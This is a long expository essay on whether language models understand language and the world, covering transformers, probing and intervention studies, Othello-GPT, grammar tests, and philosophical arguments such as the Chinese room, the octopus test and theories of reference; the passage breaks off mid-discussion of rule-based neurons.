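# Do AI language models understand and discuss the world as people do, and are they only tools?

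## How language models work, and what it would mean for one to understand

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. They converse on nearly any subject, write software, and match or beat people on many academic and professional exams. Researchers disagree about whether these systems understand what they read and write. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a debate in which one expert considers a system genuinely intelligent while another considers the same system a pattern matcher whose fluency fools people.

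The two experts may well agree on how the system behaves but differ over what "understand" requires, and that determines which facts matter. If a word gets its meaning from contact with the thing it names, one can deny without running any test that a model that has only processed text understands "key" or "cabinet". If understanding a word consists in using it properly, the relevant evidence is in the transcripts, where the model seems to use words fairly well.

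The debate over whether language models understand is heated partly because of what people think the answer implies. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) argues that they do. Masley does not claim that the models have inner experience or can do all the thinking people can. Masley objects that people who deny that AI can "really think" go on to infer that it will never plan or discover anything new, predictions that could prove wrong. Masley grants that the opposite error also does harm, as when someone comes to believe that a chatbot cares about them. People accept the statement that a forklift lifts things because it implies nothing false about forklifts. By that standard, whether "understand" fits depends on what the models can do and how they do it.

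### From the next token to the agent

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

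After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. To produce a reply, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, over and over. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

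Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, whose central operation is attention. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. In "We were sitting on the river bank", the token "bank" on its own could mean a lender or a waterside. At each layer, the network computes a query for "bank" (roughly, what kind of information would help), and for each token so far a key (what kind of information that token offers) and a value (the information itself). It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the numbers for "bank". "River" scores high and "were" scores low, so the numbers for "bank" now include information about rivers. Every layer runs many of these operations side by side, each with its own learned way of scoring relevance.

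Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of words of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers adjust the model's weights further, first using example prompts with good responses and then using human judgements of which responses are better. They train some models, called reasoning models, further still to write out intermediate steps before answering. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal. A person using a hammer supplies the goal, the steps and the corrections, but an agent supplies at least some of the steps itself, so the claim that it is only a tool needs an argument.

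### The training objective is not a description of the model

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model cannot reason or understand because it only predicts tokens, as in the formula above. They find two mistakes in it. The argument is out of date, since posttraining optimises models for things other than predicting the next token of a web page. More fundamentally, we cannot infer what a system does to meet an objective from the objective alone. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships.

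The sceptic can put the point better than the fallacy does. On the deflationary view, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, set it out, a model works by something close to counting: how often does "dog" follow "The best pet is a", and how often "cat"? That is a claim about the mechanism inside, and it could have been true. Refuting the fallacy does not refute it, and does nothing to show that models understand. It only means that someone has to open up the trained network and look. (The objective and the architecture do set some limits in advance. There are mathematical proofs, for example, about which computations a transformer can and cannot perform under given constraints.)

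### Three senses of "understand"

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes different meanings of "understanding". In one sense, understanding something means being able to answer questions about it, predict it and cope with new cases. In another, it means having an internal model that connects the facts. Some people also require conscious experience, on the grounds that nobody understands grief, for example, without having felt something like it.

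The paper separates the first two senses with two invented programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores real measurements in a table. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance. On a certain test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%. If understanding is the score itself, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If the score is only evidence of something inside the program, EQUATION has the better claim to understanding, because it represents how distance depends on time and the table does not. When a time is missing from the table, EQUATION still gives an answer and LOOK-UP cannot. So even someone who cares only about abilities has reason to prefer EQUATION, provided those abilities include handling new cases.

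Experiments on language models provide evidence about their abilities and internal organisation, but much less about experience. Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted account or measure of experience. They also ask people who make claims about understanding to name the system they mean. A bare network, a finished chatbot and a chatbot with internet access can differ a good deal, and "language models cannot do X" is often true of one and false of another.

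*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) combines the first two senses. It requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing it models and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured" and falls short of the scientific ideal because the internal model does not match its target symbol for symbol and unifies the facts only weakly.

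Internal organisation comes in degrees, and Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of it.

- **Concepts.** The model links the many appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many phrasings, in several languages and in pictures.
- **The state of the world.** The model links concepts to one another as the facts link them. It produces "Marie Curie was a physicist" because its weights connect the representation of Curie to that of physicist, and not merely because the words are a likely string. This level also covers facts that change as a text goes on.
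- **Principles.** The model replaces a heap of separate facts with a rule that generates them.

Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer that moved from memorising examples to applying a rule. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13. They showed it some of the sums but never the rule. At first it memorised those sums, scoring 100% on them and poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers examined its internal calculations and found that it was turning each number into an angle on a circle and adding the angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Angles wrap round after a full turn, so the network needed no separate step for the "modulo" part. It ran the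 calculation on circles of five different frequencies and combined the results to distinguish the right answer from nearby numbers.

This is a very clear counterexample to the counting story, but the network had only one layer and one task. It also made the switch only when training penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions. Beckmann and Queloz think that large models contain a mix of rules, stored facts, memorised passages and crude shortcuts, so the sensible question is which of them produced a given answer.

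### Why a test score leaves the question open

A test score does not show which mechanism produced it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the result on a particular occasion. A model can have an ability and still fail a test of it, for instance because the task is confusingly worded. It can also pass without the ability, because the wording of a question gives away the answer or because the test was in its training data, a problem known as contamination. In a probable case of contamination described by Keller and Eisenmann, GPT-4 did as well as people on established puzzles about what a character falsely believes, but the puzzles had very likely been in its training text. On a collection of social reasoning tests that another team wrote from scratch, it scored about ten percentage points below people. The two collections also differ in other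 ways, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a gigantic table that lists every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever a person types, the machine looks up the conversation so far and returns the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence at all. If he is right, perfect conversation does not guarantee understanding, and whether a machine understands depends partly on how it produces its answers. John Searle made a related point with his Chinese room, in which a man answers messages by following a rulebook.

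Real models could not work like Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of a hundred tokens, and even the small share that make sense would not fit in any memory anyone could build. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but as Millière and Buckner point out, they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited. Models may still only be filling gaps between memories, doing well on cases that resemble their training examples and badly on cases that do not. Sceptics have some evidence for this, since trivial changes to a task sometimes wreck a model's performance. Better tests with truly new questions help to check whether this is so, as does examining the model's internal workings.

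### Probes and interventions

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", but the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, which can lead a model to predict "is". Researchers test for this by giving a model "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is". Linzen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used distracting nouns of this kind to test an older type of network and concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough to teach it agreement. Modern models pass such tests, but they could do so either by keeping track of whether the subject is singular or plural or by using some trick.

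A probe tests whether a model's internal computations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Researchers run many sentences through the model, label each subject as singular or plural, and record the activations, which are the numbers the network computes at a chosen layer. They then train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The simplest kind computes **w** · **x** + b, where **x** is the list of activations and training sets the list of weights **w** and the constant b. A positive result means "plural" and a negative one "singular". If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain that information.

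A model may contain information that it doesn't use. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) found that in Pythia-70M, a small model, some of the internal features that mark plural nouns have no effect on the verb. To show that a model does use information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens, which is called an intervention. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri et al., 2022) studied how BERT, an early transformer, encodes number, and found that erasing this information made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

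Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found that a single direction in the activations of one late layer controlled subject-verb agreement in each of six models, which ranged from 124 million to 32 billion weights. Schiffman flipped the activations to their mirror-image positions along that direction and left everything else unchanged. Before the flip, one model continued "The key next to the cabinets" with "is" at a probability of 0.51 and "are" at 0.06. Afterwards, the probabilities were 0.01 for "is" and 0.75 for "are". When Schiffman kept flipping the activations while the models wrote freely, one of them produced "all men is created equal". The errors spread to verbs that were not used to find the direction, so the direction seems to represent grammatical number in general rather than a preference among a few particular words.

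Interventions can also mislead. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they turned it up. But when the model ran normally, the feature tracked the noun inside a subordinate clause, and the model did not use it for the agreement they were studying. A convincing case therefore needs evidence that the activation carries the fact when nobody intervenes, and that changing the activation changes the model's behaviour in the way we would expect from that fact.

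Researchers can also study a model's mistakes. When it writes the wrong verb, they can check whether the probe also reads the wrong number, and whether correcting the number corrects the verb. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did something close to this with an older network in *Under the Hood*. Their probes showed where errors in the number arose in sentences that the network got wrong, and when they used the probes to influence its processing of difficult sentences, its accuracy rose considerably. Millière and Buckner consider such results evidence, though not proof, that an internal state can be *wrong* about something, which a mere link in a causal chain cannot be.

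Grammatical number is an easy case because it is a fact about words. Solinsky and Pakhomov show in detail how their model's plural features work, but still hold that a language model's words cannot refer to people, places or things, because the model has no body or senses with which to encounter them.

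## Learning grammar and meaning from text

Linguists long expected systems of this kind to fail at grammar, but grammar is now the ability with the strongest evidence. In 1957 Noam Chomsky noted that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, although presumably nobody had ever said either. He argued that a statistical model would have to treat both as equally remote from English, so grammar could not be a matter of statistics. For decades the results seemed to support him. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, recall that a leading neural network of 2011 produced text about "consistent street forests", and that its makers were pleased because the text was mostly grammatical.

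### Tests on pairs of sentences

Researchers test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to sentences that differ in a single feature, as in the "keys to the cabinet" test. Comparing grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that differ in other ways doesn't work, because probability also depends on length, plausibility and how rare the words are. For example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is about 64 times lower, because the second sentence uses rarer words.

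"The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" have the same words before the verb, so neither has an advantage in plausibility. "Is" could still win because it is a more common word than "are", so a fuller test also uses "The key to the cabinet" and compares both verbs after each subject. A program that only counts sequences of up to four words cannot pass, because no sequence that short contains both "keys" and the verb. Putting more words between them rules out programs that count longer sequences. On sentences of this kind, GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability in all but a few cases. People who have to produce the verb themselves get it right about 85% of the time, though that is a somewhat different task. Networks have also done well on clauses nested inside clauses and on sentences like "What did the mechanic fix?", where "what" is the object of a verb several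 words later.

A model can still score well by using a shortcut. Futrell and Mahowald mention that a simple word-counting model does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a standard collection of sentence pairs. One remedy is to control the training text. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text where the subject is right next to its verb. Such text fits both "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun". The two rules can give different results only when other words separate the subject and verb. The models had never seen sentences like that, but when tested on them, they still made the verb agree with the subject.

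Transformers did less well in other controlled experiments. After training on artificial datasets, they were nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, but they failed almost completely when a test required a new structure, such as a longer chain of phrases like "the cup on the table in the kitchen". Later researchers traced part of the failure to accidental features of the required answer format, and the same kind of network did significantly better once those features were removed. The failures may therefore be due more to the test than to transformers themselves, but these results do not establish that the networks extend grammatical rules as reliably as people do.

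### What this says about human language

Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models are relevant to linguistics but don't make it obsolete. We can have a model that speaks English, they note, without knowing why English is the way it is. Some who think models are irrelevant compare neural networks to epicycles, the circles upon circles with which Ptolemy predicted the motions of the planets. Enough epicycles can fit any path, so we learn nothing about planets from a good fit, and perhaps we learn nothing about English from a network's good English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that models have learned structures that linguists believed no statistical learner could acquire, which shows that such learning is possible.

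Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) reject all of this in *Large language models are not about natural language*, a commentary on that article. They argue that human language is a system in the mind that builds nested structures of thought, whereas a language model computes probabilities over flat strings of words. Children build the structures from little input and go through stages in which they systematically say things adults never say, while models need enormous amounts of text and show no such stages.

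The "poverty of the stimulus" argument holds that something innate must guide children as they learn grammar, because the sentences they hear are compatible with many grammars, yet they reliably arrive at the right one without making the mistakes that the others would predict. Millière and Buckner agree that a model trained on trillions of words, far more than a child hears, does not refute this argument, though it does refute the stronger claim that nobody could learn syntax from data even in principle. Small models trained on roughly what a child hears would be a fairer test of the argument about children, and some researchers now train them.

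Bolhuis and colleagues rely most on "impossible languages", invented languages with rules that no human language has, such as always placing "not" after the third word. Rules in human languages apply to phrases of any length. In brain-imaging experiments, learning rules based on word position inhibited a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, but learning rules based on phrases did not. If language models learn both kinds of rules equally well, they differ from us in a basic way.

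Researchers disagree about whether language models learn English more easily than altered versions of it. Futrell and Mahowald rely on a study they co-wrote with others, in which models did learn English better. Bolhuis and colleagues object that the models did worst on randomly shuffled sentences, which have no structure and so are not a language. They add that the differences for the structured versions were small or absent, and they cite two other studies in which models learned backward English as easily as normal English. But backward text keeps the same groups of words together, so it seems a poor test of whether a learner prefers rules about phrases to rules about word position.

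If Bolhuis and colleagues are right about impossible languages, models are bad evidence about how children learn and why languages have the form they do. But the models could still have learned English, since being able to learn more languages than a child doesn't prevent a learner from learning English. The claim that models handle only flat strings is also hard to reconcile with the agreement tests, where a model that followed only word order would make the verb agree with "cabinet".

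### Three arguments that text is not enough

Chomsky's example also shows that a grammatical sentence can be nonsense, so a system might master grammar without understanding what it says. Three thought experiments try to show that no computer understands what it says, or at least none that learns only from text.

The oldest of these arguments is the Chinese room. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, describes a person who does not know Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The person receives questions in Chinese, matches the shapes of the characters, and follows the rules to produce answers that a Chinese speaker would find perfectly good. Searle argues that the person does everything a computer running the program would do but still understands no Chinese, and that if the person doesn't understand it, nothing else in the room does. He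 concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the person's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the room fails to understand it. The person is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work mentally. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply can respond that this assumes what it needs to prove, because a person who sincerely says "I don't understand Chinese" is reporting on only one of the two things now going on in their head.

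It is hard to know how far to trust intuitions about a person running a language model by hand, because GPT-3 has more than 10¹¹ weights, and at one multiplication a second a person would need over 3,000 years to work out a single token. Tests of language models also give no reason to accept or reject Searle's argument, because it applies to every program, whatever the program learned from or can do. Searle holds that only a machine with causal powers equal to the brain's could understand.

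Stevan Harnad's dictionary argument (1990) is narrower, and Harnad thought that engineers could solve the problem it raises. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) summarize the argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, but each definition leads only to more unfamiliar shapes. Harnad argued that symbols have meaning for a system only if something other than more symbols connects them to the world. Since a purely symbolic program has only symbols, he concluded that they mean something only to the people who read them. Harnad was criticizing the AI of the time, which followed handwritten rules. Language models compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the same problem arises, because the vectors of a text-trained model seem to relate only to one another.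 Opponents either deny that a link to the world is necessary or argue that models have one.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the worry directly to language models. They imagine a very clever octopus that listens in on the messages between two people on land and learns to predict them so well that it could join in. It has never seen a coconut, however, and if it had to pick one out from a group of objects, its skill with the word "coconut" would be useless. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

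1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A model trained only on text receives only form.
3. Form alone does not reveal what it relates to.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Opponents have attacked all three premises. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in the field agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

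### Inheriting reference from people

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) object to the second premise. Models learn from words that people have used to talk about things, and on a standard view in the philosophy of language, words refer because of that history of use.

In one thought experiment, a student named Luke knows about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though Gödel fits the description. Luke has never met Peano, knows almost nothing about him and could not tell him from Gödel, but his word still refers to Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. In the same way, someone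 who can't tell elms from beeches can still talk about elms. By contrast, if ants happened to trace Luke's sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

If people can refer to things without contact or knowledge, then a model's lack of contact does not in itself prevent it from referring. Whether it refers depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled this, but they note that a chatbot looks more like Luke than like the ants.

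The main objection is that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke, on whom the argument relies, said that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models have no such intentions. When a person says "A bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intention determines whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that nothing determines this when a model produces the sentence, so it has no meaning except what readers project onto it.

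Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case is that a model has just one vector for "bat", whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only at the start of the computation. After a few layers, "bat" can have quite different vectors in a text about caves and a text about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept implicit intentions, which a speaker need not be able to put into words and which they describe as connections from internal representations to behaviour. Researchers use probes and interventions to look for such connections, so by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard, whether a model has these intentions is partly an empirical question, and their description of how models work does not settle it.

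Other philosophers argue that the intention isn't necessary. Millière and Buckner report that Koch (2025) thinks the model's design can replace it, since training makes a model continue existing patterns of use, which the intention was supposed to guarantee. Pepp (2025) holds that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a reference.

Even if one of these replies works, a model may understand little about what its words refer to. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and a model could refer in the same way. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that an inherited history explains how a model's words connect to earlier human uses but does not fully explain what reference is. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that even a model whose words refer might lack any intention to assert, persuade or deceive.

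### Names that the model makes up

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even though the copier has no intentions. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask how far we can treat language models the same way, as a cultural technology that passes on meanings people have already created. This is difficult because models also write sentences that nobody has written before.

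Lederman and Mahowald begin with a program that picks single words at random from human texts. Each word it prints keeps its meaning, like a word on a photocopy. But they judge that the string as a whole means nothing, even if by chance it reads "Shakespeare was born in 1564". A modern model differs because its training makes it sensitive to whether text is intelligible. A model trained on sensible text writes sensible text, but it would presumably write gibberish if it were trained on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald think this sensitivity is enough for a new sentence to inherit meaning as a whole, even though the model has no beliefs or intentions.

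They then raise a problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre, but it is very unlikely that anyone in the training data had called him Marion Starlight, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from there.

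The name "Marion Starlight" may not get its reference to Robespierre from the person who wrote the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think it would still refer to him if a random text generator had produced the same prompt by chance. If the reference came from the reader instead, it would be hard to see why a sentence that the wind happens to draw in the sand has no meaning, since people can read that too.

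They suggest that the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, and here the attribution also predicts how the model would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. Anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore take such cases as some evidence that models have intentions. This modest conclusion rests on very few examples, and Lederman and Mahowald admit that showing how reliably models do this would take much more work. One can also resist the conclusion by denying that the invented name refers to anyone, or by following Pepp, who suggests that the model might have a more primitive ability to keep a particular thing "in mind" without full-blown beliefs and intentions.

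### Meaning as a place among other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the octopus argument's first premise. They say Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" and "aphid-sized accordion" are both meaningful, though one can't point at justice and no such accordion exists. Even for an ordinary object like a postage stamp, the physical details matter little. A country could issue stamps of clear glass, or stamps too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. These would all be stamps because, roughly, one pays for them and attaches them to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

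On this view, known as conceptual role theory, the meaning of a word consists largely in how its concept connects to others, such as "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Text is full of evidence about these connections because people with the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning them from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They do not claim that models have all of human meaning, but they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. The octopus lacks the part that concerns what coconuts look like, much as people who don't know that water is H₂O lack the part that concerns its chemistry. The word "water" already had a meaning before chemists discovered its composition.

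Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts could be internally coherent, so something beyond the connections among words must determine which one is about our world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a similar problem for the word "and", which should be the easiest case for the theory. A model may follow the rule that "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true. An electrical circuit whose output is on exactly when both inputs are on has the same structure but isn't about anything. The rule gives the meaning of "and" only if A and B already have meaning. Millière and Buckner add that Ned Block's classic version of the theory included a concept's links to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks.

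These objections are strongest against the view that meaning consists entirely of relations among words. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that a model has an important part of meaning, and that claim still holds if something else connects the network of concepts to the world.

### Functions acquired in later training

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the training of chatbots can provide such a tie. They draw on theories of how a physical state, such as the firing of a neuron, can be about something. According to most of these theories, the state must carry information about the thing. This isn't enough, because smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, since smoke can't be wrong about fire. The state must also have the function of carrying that information, which it acquires through evolution or learning. For example, some neurons in the visual system have the function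 of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for doing so. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

A language model plausibly meets the first requirement indirectly, since the world shaped what people wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière also dispute the octopus argument's third premise, arguing that form isn't as separate from meaning as Bender and Koller suppose. For example, people tend to describe events in the order they happened and to mention related things close together.

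The second requirement is harder to meet, because predicting the next token is a task about text, and a model that predicts wrongly has made an error about the text rather than about the world. But developers then train chatbots on human judgements of their answers, and they tell the raters to reward truthfulness, among other things. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so this training gives the model the function of producing statements that fit the facts. When it produces a false one, it misrepresents the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude only this much, and do not claim that such a model understands anything.

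Lederman and Mahowald object that the account wrongly separates models that have had this training from base models, which have not but also write text that seems meaningful. They suspect that base models could invent names like "Marion Starlight" too. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow only that a base model might acquire suitable functions in some areas from examples in its prompt. Another problem is that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. This need not defeat the account, because a state can have a function that it often fails to perform, but it makes it less clear that the function is to track the facts rather than the raters' opinions.

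On this account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds from millions of such recordings. Its concepts would be rich in sights, sounds and movements. But like a language model, it would have learned from records of others' interactions with the world and would still need a function that concerns the world.

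### Concepts tied to the senses

Whether a model's words refer to the right things is a separate question from how closely its concepts resemble ours. Words like "red" and "rough" are good test cases for the second question, because text might convey how colours and textures relate to one another without conveying how they look or feel.

Text conveys a good deal about colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments in which Patel and Pavlick showed models a few colour words with their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen, and then asked for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3, which had learned only from text, did well. It could hardly have done so unless it already had the colours in roughly the right arrangement, with red nearer to orange than to green. In a larger study, Li and colleagues compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 networks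 trained only on images. They found that a linear mapping could translate between the two kinds of representation, and that the match improved as the models grew. Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that a matching structure is not enough for meaning, since some mapping can be found between almost any two sets of things. The colour results are still good evidence for Piantadosi and Hill's claim that text carries the relations among concepts, even concepts that people learn by looking.

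Text still leaves out some of what people know about a concept. Piantadosi and Hill cite studies in which models trained on text and other kinds of data matched human judgements better than models trained on text alone. This fits their view that each new source of information adds to a concept that already had some content. It is less clear what kind of data could add the feel of kicking a ball, since people seldom describe it in words and pictures show the kick only from the outside.

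## Tracking the state of a world: board games, maps and orbits

Following a story requires keeping track of what is true in it, as well as knowing how its words relate to one another. If a character locks a door and throws the key down a well, a sensible continuation has to treat the door as locked, even if the next two pages never mention it. Researchers have looked for an internal record of such facts mostly in small networks trained on games and maps, where they know the true state at every step and can compare it with what they find in the network.

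### What counts as a world model

People use the term "world model" for quite different things. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a minimal definition and illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a living room, and a camera (the function α) turns it into an image. The first part of the robot's network, f₁, turns the image into activations. Suppose that a simple function g can read the robot's position on a floor plan off those activations. If φ stands for measuring that position in the room itself, the network contains a world model when

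φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

In other words, reading the activations gives the same answer as measuring the room. The function g has to be simple, like a linear probe, because otherwise g itself might compute the position. The model counts as learned only if an equally simple function can't read the position directly from the camera image. The network *uses* the model only if its later layers compute the robot's movements from it. Good performance alone isn't enough, so the definition excludes a program that looks up its answers in a table, like Block's machine.

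Many people require more than this of a world model. Some require global consistency, meaning that the network treats a situation the same way however it came about, and that the pieces of its model fit together into one possible world. Another requirement is that the network can run the model forward, to plan or to answer questions such as "what if I turned left here?" Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave out this second requirement. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) quotes a definition from Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, that requires "persistent, stable, updatable" representations. Marcus compares this to a physics engine. A network could pass the minimal test and fail both of the others, so people who disagree about whether language models have world models may still agree about the results of every experiment.

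### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but it takes some work to figure out who owns them.

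Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token. They gave the network no information about the rules or the board, not even which squares were neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from part of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. In new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they also trained a version on random games, leaving out every game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

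They then tried to read the board from the activations. For each square, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(W**x**)

where **x** is the list of 512 activations at one layer, the matrix W (weights here, not the world) turns them into scores for "black", "white" and "empty", and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This failed on more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the same probe on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂**x**)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, brought the error down to 1.7% at the best layer. On an untrained network its error stayed above 25%, so the probe was not simply working out the board by itself.

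The linear probe failed because it was trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The players alternate, so the same activations mean "black" on one turn and "white" on the next, and no single weighted sum of them can give the colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

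Li and colleagues edited this board to find out whether the network uses it. They stopped the computation partway through a game, adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour (E6 from white to black, for example), and let the computation continue. Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the legal moves missing and the illegal ones included. The edit reduced these errors from an average of 2.68 per case, when the network was still predicting moves for the old board, to 0.12. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, which the network cannot have seen in training. Errors on those boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got much the same result more simply, by adding the probe's vector for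 "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

This clearly meets the minimal definition. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that they too had learned the layout of the board.

### A board made of local rules

A person following a game updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It has to compute the current board from the whole list of moves in a few steps, and it seems to do so with many rules that each cover a small part of the board.

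*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which earlier work had found in a single neuron (one of the network's basic computing units). If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's estimate of who owns B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is only a good guess, because the rule does not depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4. The rule also applies only to those squares, whereas a person learns one rule about trapping discs and applies it anywhere on the board.

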